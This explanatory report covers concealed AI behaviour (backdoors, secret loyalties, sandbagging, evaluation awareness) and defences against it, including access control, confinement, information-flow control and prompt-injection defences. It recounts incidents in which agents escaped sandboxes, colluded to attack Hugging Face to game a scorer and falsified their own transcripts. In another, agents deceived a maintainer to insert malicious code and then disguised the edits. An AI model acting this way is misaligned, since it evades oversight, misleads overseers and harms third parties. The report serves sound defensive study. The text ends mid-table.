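# Detecting and restricting concealed behaviour in AI systems: access control, verification and transparency

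## What concealed behaviour is and how it differs from error

Concealed behaviour is behaviour that an AI system shows under some conditions but that ordinary examination does not reveal. Someone may have planted it, training may have produced it unintentionally, or the system may be withholding an ability or a fact. The system may or may not intend to hide anything. Developers, regulators and customers judge a system largely by how it behaves while they examine it, and concealed behaviour makes their examination a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

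Most of these systems are language models, programs that take in text and generate more of it, a small piece at a time. A model consists mainly of *weights*, numbers that are set during training, often many billions of them. When a user enters text, the computer combines it with the weights to produce *activations*, further numbers that are specific to that input and lead to the output. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read a model's tendencies from them the way a programmer reads code. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill or a rule of conduct. It can also add a behaviour that the model's users know nothing about.

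An *agent* is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a *tool call*. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input. Before answering or acting, many models also write a *chain of thought*, which is the text they produce while reasoning. This text is useful evidence of how the model reached a result, though it can be incomplete or misleading. An examiner with *black-box access* sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with *white-box access* also sees its weights and activations.

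### Five cases

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention a model that earlier researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers if the user's name is Alice, so an examiner who never uses that name sees only normal behaviour.

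A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the disposition on purpose and left it undisclosed. It classifies these loyalties by the breadth of their triggers, from one narrow cue to the model's ongoing assessment of its situation, and of their actions, from one prescribed act to whatever the model judges useful. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is a backdoor that serves a particular party, while one that is broad in both has no single trigger for a tester to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) cites a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This was a secret loyalty only if someone instilled the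 habit deliberately, and an accident of training would look the same from outside.

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability on a test. An agent might, for example, do badly on an evaluation because it has reasoned that a low score makes it more likely to be deployed.

To behave well only when tested, a model needs *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers worry, for example, about a system that acts helpfully throughout its trials and turns against its users after release. Smith and colleagues treat this as a future possibility, but they measured something close to the awareness it would need. They showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of prompts and asked what job the writer of each one would most likely have. It very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for prompts from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, but rarely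 did so for prompts from real products.

In the last case, an agent takes an unauthorised action and does not report it. In a widely used experimental scenario, a model acts as a trading bot and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit it or lie. If it lies, it is concealing a past event, which involves neither a trigger nor recognising a test.

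### Error, blind spots and role-play

A model whose training data stop at a certain date will make mistakes about later events, both in the laboratory and in use. Hallucination, the generation of content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, also occurs in both settings. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from deception because the system gains nothing from the user's false belief. It prescribes better data and training for hallucination, and adversarial tests and governance for deception. A single wrong answer does not show whether hallucination or deception produced it. Sandbagging and incompetence yield the same low score, and a tester can tell them apart only by changing the conditions and checking whether the score changes.

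Other behaviour stays unknown because nobody has looked. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. The recommendations tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive the model reported to, though no instruction asked for that. Nothing hid this tendency, and it appeared once somebody ran the right comparison. The boundary with concealed behaviour is not sharp, since a backdoor also appears once somebody types the trigger, but a tester would have to guess more to find the backdoor.

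Role-play is harder to distinguish from deception. One MASK prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, that there has been an incident, and that the President is asking whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance and stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK's rules would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real, because larger and newer models, when asked, mostly judged such prompts implausible as real instructions, and a message telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its normal identity. As they concede, the question about plausibility is leading, so a model may notice the fiction only when someone raises it.

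A different prompt gave the opposite result. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. They conclude that the prompt had changed what the model took to be true, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake.

### Whether a model can deceive

*Deceptive behaviour* is concealed behaviour in which the system acts so as to give its overseers a false belief. It is hard to decide what counts as acting "so as to" mislead. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape alone. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make the opponent think, and would act otherwise if the opponent thought differently. They want a detector to find only this last kind of deception, which they call strategic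 when an AI system does it, because a system capable of it could also work against the tests meant to catch it.

An observer has to vary the circumstances to place a behaviour on this scale. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and has no view of the owner's beliefs. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. An observer cannot tell which from the summaries alone, though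 Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely.

On one view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. An observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. A dog's desires are easy to guess, but a language model's desires are uncertain and its beliefs shift with the prompt, so an observer knows neither well enough to infer the other. A model that only converses also takes no actions that could be compared with its statements. An agent provides better evidence, because an observer can find that it did one thing and reported another.

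Chen and colleagues try to avoid the problem by defining deception by its effects, without reference to intention. They count a signal from an AI system as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. But applying this definition still requires establishing what the system believes and what its objective is, which Smith and colleagues find very hard to do.

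Much protective work can go ahead without settling whether a system is scheming, mistaken or playing a part. *Least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, stops an agent from emailing a file in all three cases. *Information-flow control*, the enforcement of rules on which data may influence which outputs or actions, also works regardless of motive, as do checks that nobody has tampered with training data or weights. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a system meets a *specification*, an exact statement of what it must or must not do, for all inputs in a stated set. Disclosure duties fall on companies, which publish test results in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a new model. Testers can also measure whether a model's behaviour changes as the signs of a test become more obvious, without a theory of what the model believes.

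Attribution is unavoidable when a mechanism's output is the verdict "deceptive". A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property such as dishonesty from a model's activations, learns from labelled examples. If the labels mix lies with reflexes and role-play, it is unclear what a good score means. A chain of thought in which the model states its intent to mislead gives a much firmer label, but relying on such statements alone means counting every unwritten deception as honest. Audits for hidden aims fall in between. They try to establish what the model is really after, but in an *auditing game*, where one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and other teams try to find it, the behaviour that the first team trained in is at least known.

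### The Volkswagen defeat device

The Volkswagen emissions case, from outside AI, has the same structure, and its facts are settled. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that ran full emission controls only during official tests.

In such a test the car stands on a dynamometer, a fixture that lets its wheels turn in place, while a driver follows a set speed profile. The main American cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The profile is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, which also means a manufacturer knows exactly what its car will face. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine software and found a monitor that compared the distance covered over time with stored profiles of known tests.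 While the car's progress matched one of them, the engine ran clean; once it matched none, the software switched to settings that polluted more.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on five routes in California. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had been below the limit on a laboratory dynamometer. The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly roads, so a gap between laboratory and road results does not by itself prove that a car has a defeat device.

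Regulators took more than a year to learn why Volkswagen cars' emissions differed between laboratory tests and the road. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice, employees gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems, while the regulators asked more specific questions and threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Two weeks later, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

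Manufacturers were already required to describe and justify every device that altered the emission controls. Volkswagen left this one out, and the regulators had no independent way to check for the omission. Testing under conditions that the software was not programmed to recognise as a test revealed the discrepancy but not its cause.

Inspecting the software could have explained it. Contag and colleagues later built a tool that found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software images, taking under two minutes per image on average. But by then they knew what pattern to look for, and the tool did not cover a timer-based device they had found by hand in a Fiat. They could also read program code with a named variable for the test mode, whereas a neural network's weights contain no such label.

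A regulator might have demanded proof that the exhaust treatment worked equally well inside and outside the test profile. No valid proof could have existed for these cars. But the regulator would have needed the code and a specification that allowed for the legal exceptions, such as starting the engine. Contag and colleagues also stress that software this complex is hard to verify.

Restricting the software's access to data would have helped least. Without the steering-wheel angle, which later versions used as a further clue, it would still have had speed and time. The company that would have set the permissions was also the one hiding the function. Nobody had to decide whether the car meant to deceive, because the intentions were those of engineers and their supervisors.

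### Revealing, restricting and two kinds of mistake

When a mechanism reveals concealed behaviour, somebody still has to act on the finding. The road measurements, for example, did not themselves make the exhaust cleaner. A mechanism that restricts a system limits what it can bring about, even if nobody ever learns what it was disposed to do. Chen and colleagues accordingly list cutting tool access to the minimum among the remedies for deception, alongside detection methods. However, a restriction covers only the actions that someone thought to restrict, so an agent that is allowed to email customers can mislead them without exceeding its permissions.

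A detector can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* flags harmless behaviour, and a *miss* lets concealed behaviour through. The defeat device had to detect tests, so its designers also had to choose which error to risk more. Missing a test would have exposed them, so early versions assumed the car was being tested until something ruled it out. This led to false alarms, in which the software treated ordinary driving as a test. In 2012 exhaust hardware began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They changed the software to start in road mode and added the steering-wheel check to recognise tests more reliably.

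Overseers of AI systems face the same choice, usually with far more harmless cases than harmful ones. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a concealed harmful act, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations it will find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so reviewers must check about 106 alarms for each real case they find. A stricter threshold would give reviewers fewer alarms to check, but the monitor would miss more real cases without anyone noticing.

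## Restricting what an AI system can reach

Access control determines which people and programs may use which files, devices and services. Engineers developed its main ideas when many users first had to share one large computer, and they needed protection that did not depend on knowing what a user intended. An AI agent poses a similar problem. If an agent cannot reach a company's customer records, it cannot leak them, whether it has a hidden aim or has misread its instructions.

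### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the recommendations of a panel of specialists. The panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. Guards and locks don't stop this person, who is already allowed to use the computer, so the protection has to come from whatever controls the running of programs.

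The panel's design divides a computer system into *subjects*, which are the users and programs that request access, and *objects*, which are the data, programs and devices they request access to. An *access matrix* has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists what that subject may do with that object, such as read, write or run it. A *reference monitor* checks every attempted access against the matrix and blocks any that the matrix does not allow.

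Anderson sets three requirements for the hardware and software that check access. Programs must not be able to tamper with this security mechanism. The mechanism must check every access, and any program that can skip the check becomes part of the mechanism and has to meet the same standards. The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

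One of Honeywell's computers, the HIS 635, failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, for essential functions such as input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off. Any checking then fell to GCOS III itself. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and teams of authorised attackers had already broken through its protections.

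Such attacks could show that a system was insecure, but Anderson points out that when a team fails to break in, the result depends on the team's skill and the system's security remains unknown. Behavioural tests of AI models have the same weakness. A small reference monitor offers a way round it, because people can analyse a short piece of checking code even when they cannot analyse the model that the code restricts.

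The reference monitor can still fail if the computer misidentifies a user, the hardware malfunctions, or the people who build the software leave a hidden way in. To prevent the last of these, Anderson wanted vetted staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment.

### Eight design principles

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing such protection, including least privilege. *Complete mediation* means checking every access, as Anderson required, and *economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small, as he preferred. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses access unless someone has expressly granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which people outside cannot use to get in and people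 inside may use only in an emergency.

*Separation of privilege* makes an important action depend on more than one condition, such as the approval of two people. *Least common mechanism* minimises what users share, because anything they share can carry information from one to another. The other two principles are *open design*, which means security must not depend on keeping the design secret, and *psychological acceptability*, which means controls must be easy enough to use properly.

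A designer can follow all eight design principles and still leave a flaw that lets people get around the intended limits. Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that even systems built with security as an important aim had such flaws, and that nobody yet had a complete method for keeping them out of large general-purpose systems.

### An email and calendar agent

Suppose that a purchasing manager uses an agent to arrange meetings with suppliers. The agent can affect the world only through tool calls. Ordinary software, here called the gateway, checks each call against an access matrix before carrying it out, so it acts as the reference monitor. It also writes the activity log. The manager sets these permissions:

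| | Scheduling folder | Rest of mailbox | Calendar | Outgoing mail | Activity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | none | read, add events | reply within scheduling threads | none |
| Manager | read, write, delete | read, write, delete | read, add, change, delete | send to anyone | read |

Suppose the agent has a secret loyalty to one supplier, Norwood. It cannot send Norwood the rival bids, because they are in a part of the mailbox that it cannot read. It also cannot delete a rival's appointment from the calendar or remove the record of what it has done. If it writes a tool call for any of these, the gateway refuses and logs the call, which may be the first sign that something is wrong.

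The agent could still favour Norwood within its permissions. It could offer the rivals inconvenient times, or tell one of them that the manager no longer wanted to meet. It could also tell Norwood which competitors had appointments, since it reads the calendar and has good reason to write to Norwood. The task requires the permissions for all of these acts, so the gateway allows them.

The manager can narrow this gap by giving the agent less to do. If the gateway fills in a fixed message and the agent supplies only a time, the agent can no longer invent a cancellation or name a competitor. If the manager instead approves every message herself, she will probably catch a false cancellation, but she may not notice that one rival always gets the worst slot. Either change takes away some of the convenience she wanted from an agent.

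### Confinement and the confused deputy

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gives a general description of leaks like the one to Norwood. A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants the program to do its work without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this *confinement* and distinguished three kinds of channel through which data can leak. The program may write the data somewhere its owner can later read. It may hide information in a message it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services. Or it may use a *covert channel*, which was not designed to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the computer, which other programs can observe.

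The scheduling agent has nowhere to leave data for Norwood to collect, but even with the fixed message, it could hide a little information in which free hour it proposes. The manager can shrink this channel by letting the gateway choose the hour. Closing every covert channel is much harder, because any effect that an outsider can observe might serve as one. Lampson also argued that confinement has to be transitive, meaning that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well.

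A program with no hidden aim can also misuse its access. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norman Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for extra output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler was a deputy acting for two parties, and it used authority from one to carry out the other's request.

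An email agent is in the same position whenever it reads a message from a stranger. The agent can see its manager's calendar, which the stranger cannot, and the message may ask for what the calendar contains. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. With capabilities, users would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file along with its name, and this user had no ticket for the billing file. The remedy is harder to apply to a language model, which takes in the manager's instructions and the stranger's message as a single text. Rules that attach labels to data are one response.

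### An argument that does not depend on motive

The case for access control as a protection against concealed behaviour is a short argument:

1. A particular harm requires access to a particular resource.
2. The system has no access to that resource.
3. Therefore the system cannot cause that harm, whatever it is disposed to do.

The conclusion follows from the premises whether the cause is a backdoor, a secret loyalty or an honest mistake. However, overseers have to name a specific harm, because someone can check "the agent cannot leak the rival bids" against the matrix but cannot check "the agent cannot harm the company" that way.

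Both premises are easy to get wrong. An agent lacks access to a resource only if the boundary is complete, meaning that no service or person within its reach can access the resource for it. Something other than the agent's compliance must also enforce the boundary, because an instruction in a prompt does not remove access. The first premise fails when the permissions the task needs are already enough to do the harm, as with the inconvenient meeting times. Incidents in July 2026 tested all of this.

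### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI ran tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software they are given. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main independent account of what went wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced it with a researcher from Redwood Research after OpenAI let them work on its premises.

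OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate *sandboxes*, closed environments for running programs, which were meant to isolate the agents fully from one another. About 1,200 of them nevertheless communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some ran their own code on its servers. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They aimed to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

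The boundary was incomplete because the agents all used one service for installing software packages, which, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. Sharing the service in this way goes against the principle of least common mechanism and breaks Lampson's rule that anything a confined program calls must itself be confined or trusted. There had also been warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had used the service to communicate in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The dates alone do not show how well OpenAI's staff understood these events at the time.

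OpenAI also reports that the agents left their sandboxes through a previously unknown flaw in the same service. This boundary never met Anderson's requirements, because it relied on a general-purpose product that was not built to separate users, whereas he asked for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. A boundary that met his requirements might have held, but agents that do useful work usually depend on a lot of software that nobody has analysed to that standard, and capable agents may still find flaws in it that the designers missed. Designers can at least share fewer services among agents and put a second barrier behind each one, so that a single unknown flaw does not give agents access to the internet.

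The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. Where the agents gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer and not people, but false entries also mislead human readers.

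By 13 July the agents had found no way to remove or alter entries already in their transcripts. Locking the stored transcripts would not have helped, because the false entries were already wrong when they were written. A developer has to record each action outside the agent's reach, at the point where another system carries it out. In the scheduling example, the gateway logs the calls it executes. Anderson's first requirement for the reference monitor also applies to the recorder, so no program that the recorder watches may be able to tamper with it.

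METR's figures are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small share of the activity they were investigating.

### Harm within the permissions granted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident later the same month. It gave agents running on seven models a cyber-security challenge in a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have.

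In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

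These agents had the access their actions required, so the argument from missing access did not apply to them. AISI had given them the whole internet for a purpose that needed only downloads, and the extra access was enough for an attempt at serious harm. The open connection also partly undid the separation between runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The sandboxes kept the machines apart, but the internet gave the agents a public place to write and read, which let them communicate through the first of Lampson's channels.

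Restricting what an agent can read can also deny it information that would help it tell a test from real use. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent that it had placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Limits stated in a prompt

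Both incidents are relevant to whether a limit can depend on the model's restraint. During the attack on Hugging Face, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research. An agent's recognition of a limit is therefore poor evidence that it will comply.

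AISI had not told its agents to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people because, it explains, such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to give a model acceptable aims and conduct. The incident therefore does not show whether an explicit prohibition would have worked. Anthropic disclosed four cases that summer in which the prompt described a simulation but a misconfiguration left the agents connected to the real internet, so the prompt was the only thing restricting them.

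Newer models do not necessarily show more restraint. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another model simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. With its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The tests measured what the model attempts when nothing stops it, and designers should assume the same behaviour when setting permissions.

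Official advice also favours restricting access. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that operators can revoke, and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown.

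### AISI's new safeguards and the cost of tight limits

The unauthorised activity in AISI's tests began on 25 July, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and that AISI depended on human vigilance where a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

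AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, so staff must now justify access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It had introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task during a run. It had also reassessed its evaluation designs on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and promised to check that each task can be solved in the intended way. This check matters because impossible or wrongly specified tasks featured in both AISI's incident and OpenAI's.

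The main practical objection to tight limits is that they make agents less useful. A cyber test without any internet access would be a poor measure of what a real attacker could do, and a scheduling agent needs to read the calendar. Finer permissions solve part of this problem. An agent that needs to download tools can be given access only to approved sites, and one that needs to send mail can be allowed to write only to certain people. AISI already used such network controls in its other evaluations, but had judged open access an acceptable risk for this evaluation when it was testing earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A permission that was safe for one model may therefore need review when a stronger model takes over the same task.

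Even with finer permissions, the agent can still choose how to use the access it keeps. The purchasing manager's gateway can check that a message is going to Norwood and that the agent is allowed to write to Norwood, but these checks do not show whether the message contains something the agent read in the calendar.

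## Tracking where information may flow

An agent that may both read secrets and send mail can leak those secrets. The purchasing manager's agent, for example, could copy her calendar into a message to Norwood. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but would also stop the agent from doing its work. Information-flow control keeps both permissions and tracks the data instead. Software labels each item as it enters the system, passes the label on to everything derived from that item, and checks the label before the agent sends anything or takes any other action.

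### Labels for secrecy and for trust

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out rules to keep secret data from people without clearance. Kenneth Biba's rules of 1977 instead protect trustworthiness, by keeping doubtful data from influencing anything that needs reliable input. Recent systems for AI agents combine the two approaches. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES, which in its simplest form labels each item of data as either public or secret, and as either trusted or untrusted.

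These labels form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a *join*. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Secret ranks above public, and untrusted ranks above trusted, because secret or untrusted data may go to fewer places. When software combines two items, the result gets the join of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

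A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join of two such labels keeps only the readers who are on both lists. Suppose the manager and her assistant may read the calendar, while the manager and Norwood may read Norwood's emails. Only the manager may read a reply that draws on both, so the gateway refuses to send it to Norwood. The gateway also blocks a reply that only offers a free hour, because the free hours come from the calendar. The manager has to permit an exception to get any meetings arranged.

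### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what such rules should achieve, which they called *noninterference*. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can change what the second observes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, prefers this definition to earlier ones based on access control, because a system can follow every access rule and still be obviously insecure.

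In Rushby's version, a machine starts in a fixed state and processes a sequence of actions, α. Each action *a* belongs to a party, dom(*a*), and a policy states which parties may influence which others. The function purge(α, *v*) deletes from α every action by a party that may not influence *v*. The output of *a*, performed after α, is test(α, *a*). The machine is secure if, for every α and *a*:

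test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α, dom(*a*)), *a*)

In words, each party always gets the output it would have got if the parties forbidden to influence it had done nothing at all.

Nobody can try every sequence of actions, but Goguen and Meseguer showed that checking single steps is enough. The checker first decides which states of the machine look alike to each party. Two states that look alike to a party must give it the same output, and must still look alike to it after the same action. An action by anyone forbidden to pass information to that party must not change how the state looks to it. If every step meets these conditions, no sequence of actions can pass forbidden information to that party.

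Strict noninterference would rule out the scheduling agent. If Norwood asks whether Tuesday at three is free, the answer depends on the manager's entries, which Norwood may not see. Rushby therefore develops a version of noninterference for policies that let information pass only through a named intermediary, such as a program that releases selected secrets. Deciding what the intermediary should release is a separate problem.

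The definition also rests on assumptions stated in *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on the 1982 paper: the machine holds no secrets at the start, information enters only through commands, and people learn things only through the outputs in the model. If the model leaves out timing, the proof does not cover what an observer can learn by timing the machine's responses.

### A payment to the wrong account

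Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. Suppose that the manager asks her agent to pay an invoice that a supplier called Acme has emailed:

1. The request comes from the manager, so the software labels it trusted.
2. The email tool fetches the invoice. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so the tool labels the text untrusted.
3. A language model extracts the account number, which inherits the untrusted label.
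4. The agent writes a call to the payment tool, with this number as the recipient.
5. The payment tool accepts only trusted recipients, so the gateway refuses the call.

The gateway would block the payment even if the invoice were more convincing, or honest, because it does not judge whether the account looks suspicious. The payment can go ahead if the account number comes from a register of suppliers that only the company's staff can edit. If the agent stores the invoice on Monday and the manager asks for payment on Tuesday, the stored number keeps its label.

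The invoice may also contain a *prompt injection*, text that a model is meant only to read but obeys as an instruction, so it matters which model reads the invoice. Because a language model reads its whole context as one text, software cannot reliably tell which part led to a given output. Labelling each output with the join of the labels on everything in the context is safe, but a single untrusted email then makes every later action untrusted, including a payment to the right account.

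### Separating the planner from untrusted text

One solution is to use two models. A *planner* sees only trusted input and decides which tools to call, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and cannot call tools. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planner turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs. The quarantined model supplies values such as the account number, and the program passes them to the tools. The invoice can no longer change the plan, but it can still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against each tool's policy.

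FIDES lets the planner keep deciding step by step. It labels the planner's context, and when a tool returns a result with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have the quarantined model process it. The planner can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the more restrictive label, and its later calls to tools that require a trusted context will fail.

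Sometimes the planner needs only a small fact, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A policy may let the planner act on that answer because an attacker can influence only one bit. Microsoft (2026) has included FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a step that changes the variable actually runs. If a secret causes that step to be skipped, the variable is still labelled public, although its unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. The paper also introduces the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. Code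 that a model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

Their main theorem extends noninterference to language models, whose answers vary at random. It compares two runs that differ only in data the observer may not see. If both always finish, the observer must get each possible result with the same probability in both. A run may also fail to finish, for instance because a check blocks it, and the theorem then allows a small difference. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each result in the two runs. Each set adds up to less than 1 if its run sometimes fails to finish. The theorem guarantees a third set, ω, such that:

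μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result, and ω adds up to at most 1

Suppose one secret leads to "yes" with probability 0.5, "no" with 0.3 and no result with 0.2, while another leads to them with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The larger probability is 0.5 for both "yes" and "no". These add up to 1, so the theorem allows this pair. The observer could learn a little about the secret from the result, but Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average chance of not finishing, here 0.15.

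The proofs were checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the theorems apply to the program that actually runs the agent and calls the model. A programmer can still *endorse* an untrusted value, which means relabelling it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with prompt injections in the data. The figures below for FIDES and for a basic planner with labels but no variables come from Costa and colleagues, who used GPT-4o. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. SPA, by Girrens and Wang, fixes a complete plan before any tool runs. They tested it on all of AgentDojo and on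 their own extension, in which later requests reuse earlier results. The task completion figures are for runs without attacks.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | Banking | 0 | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | Banking | 0 | 65.0% | 52.5% |
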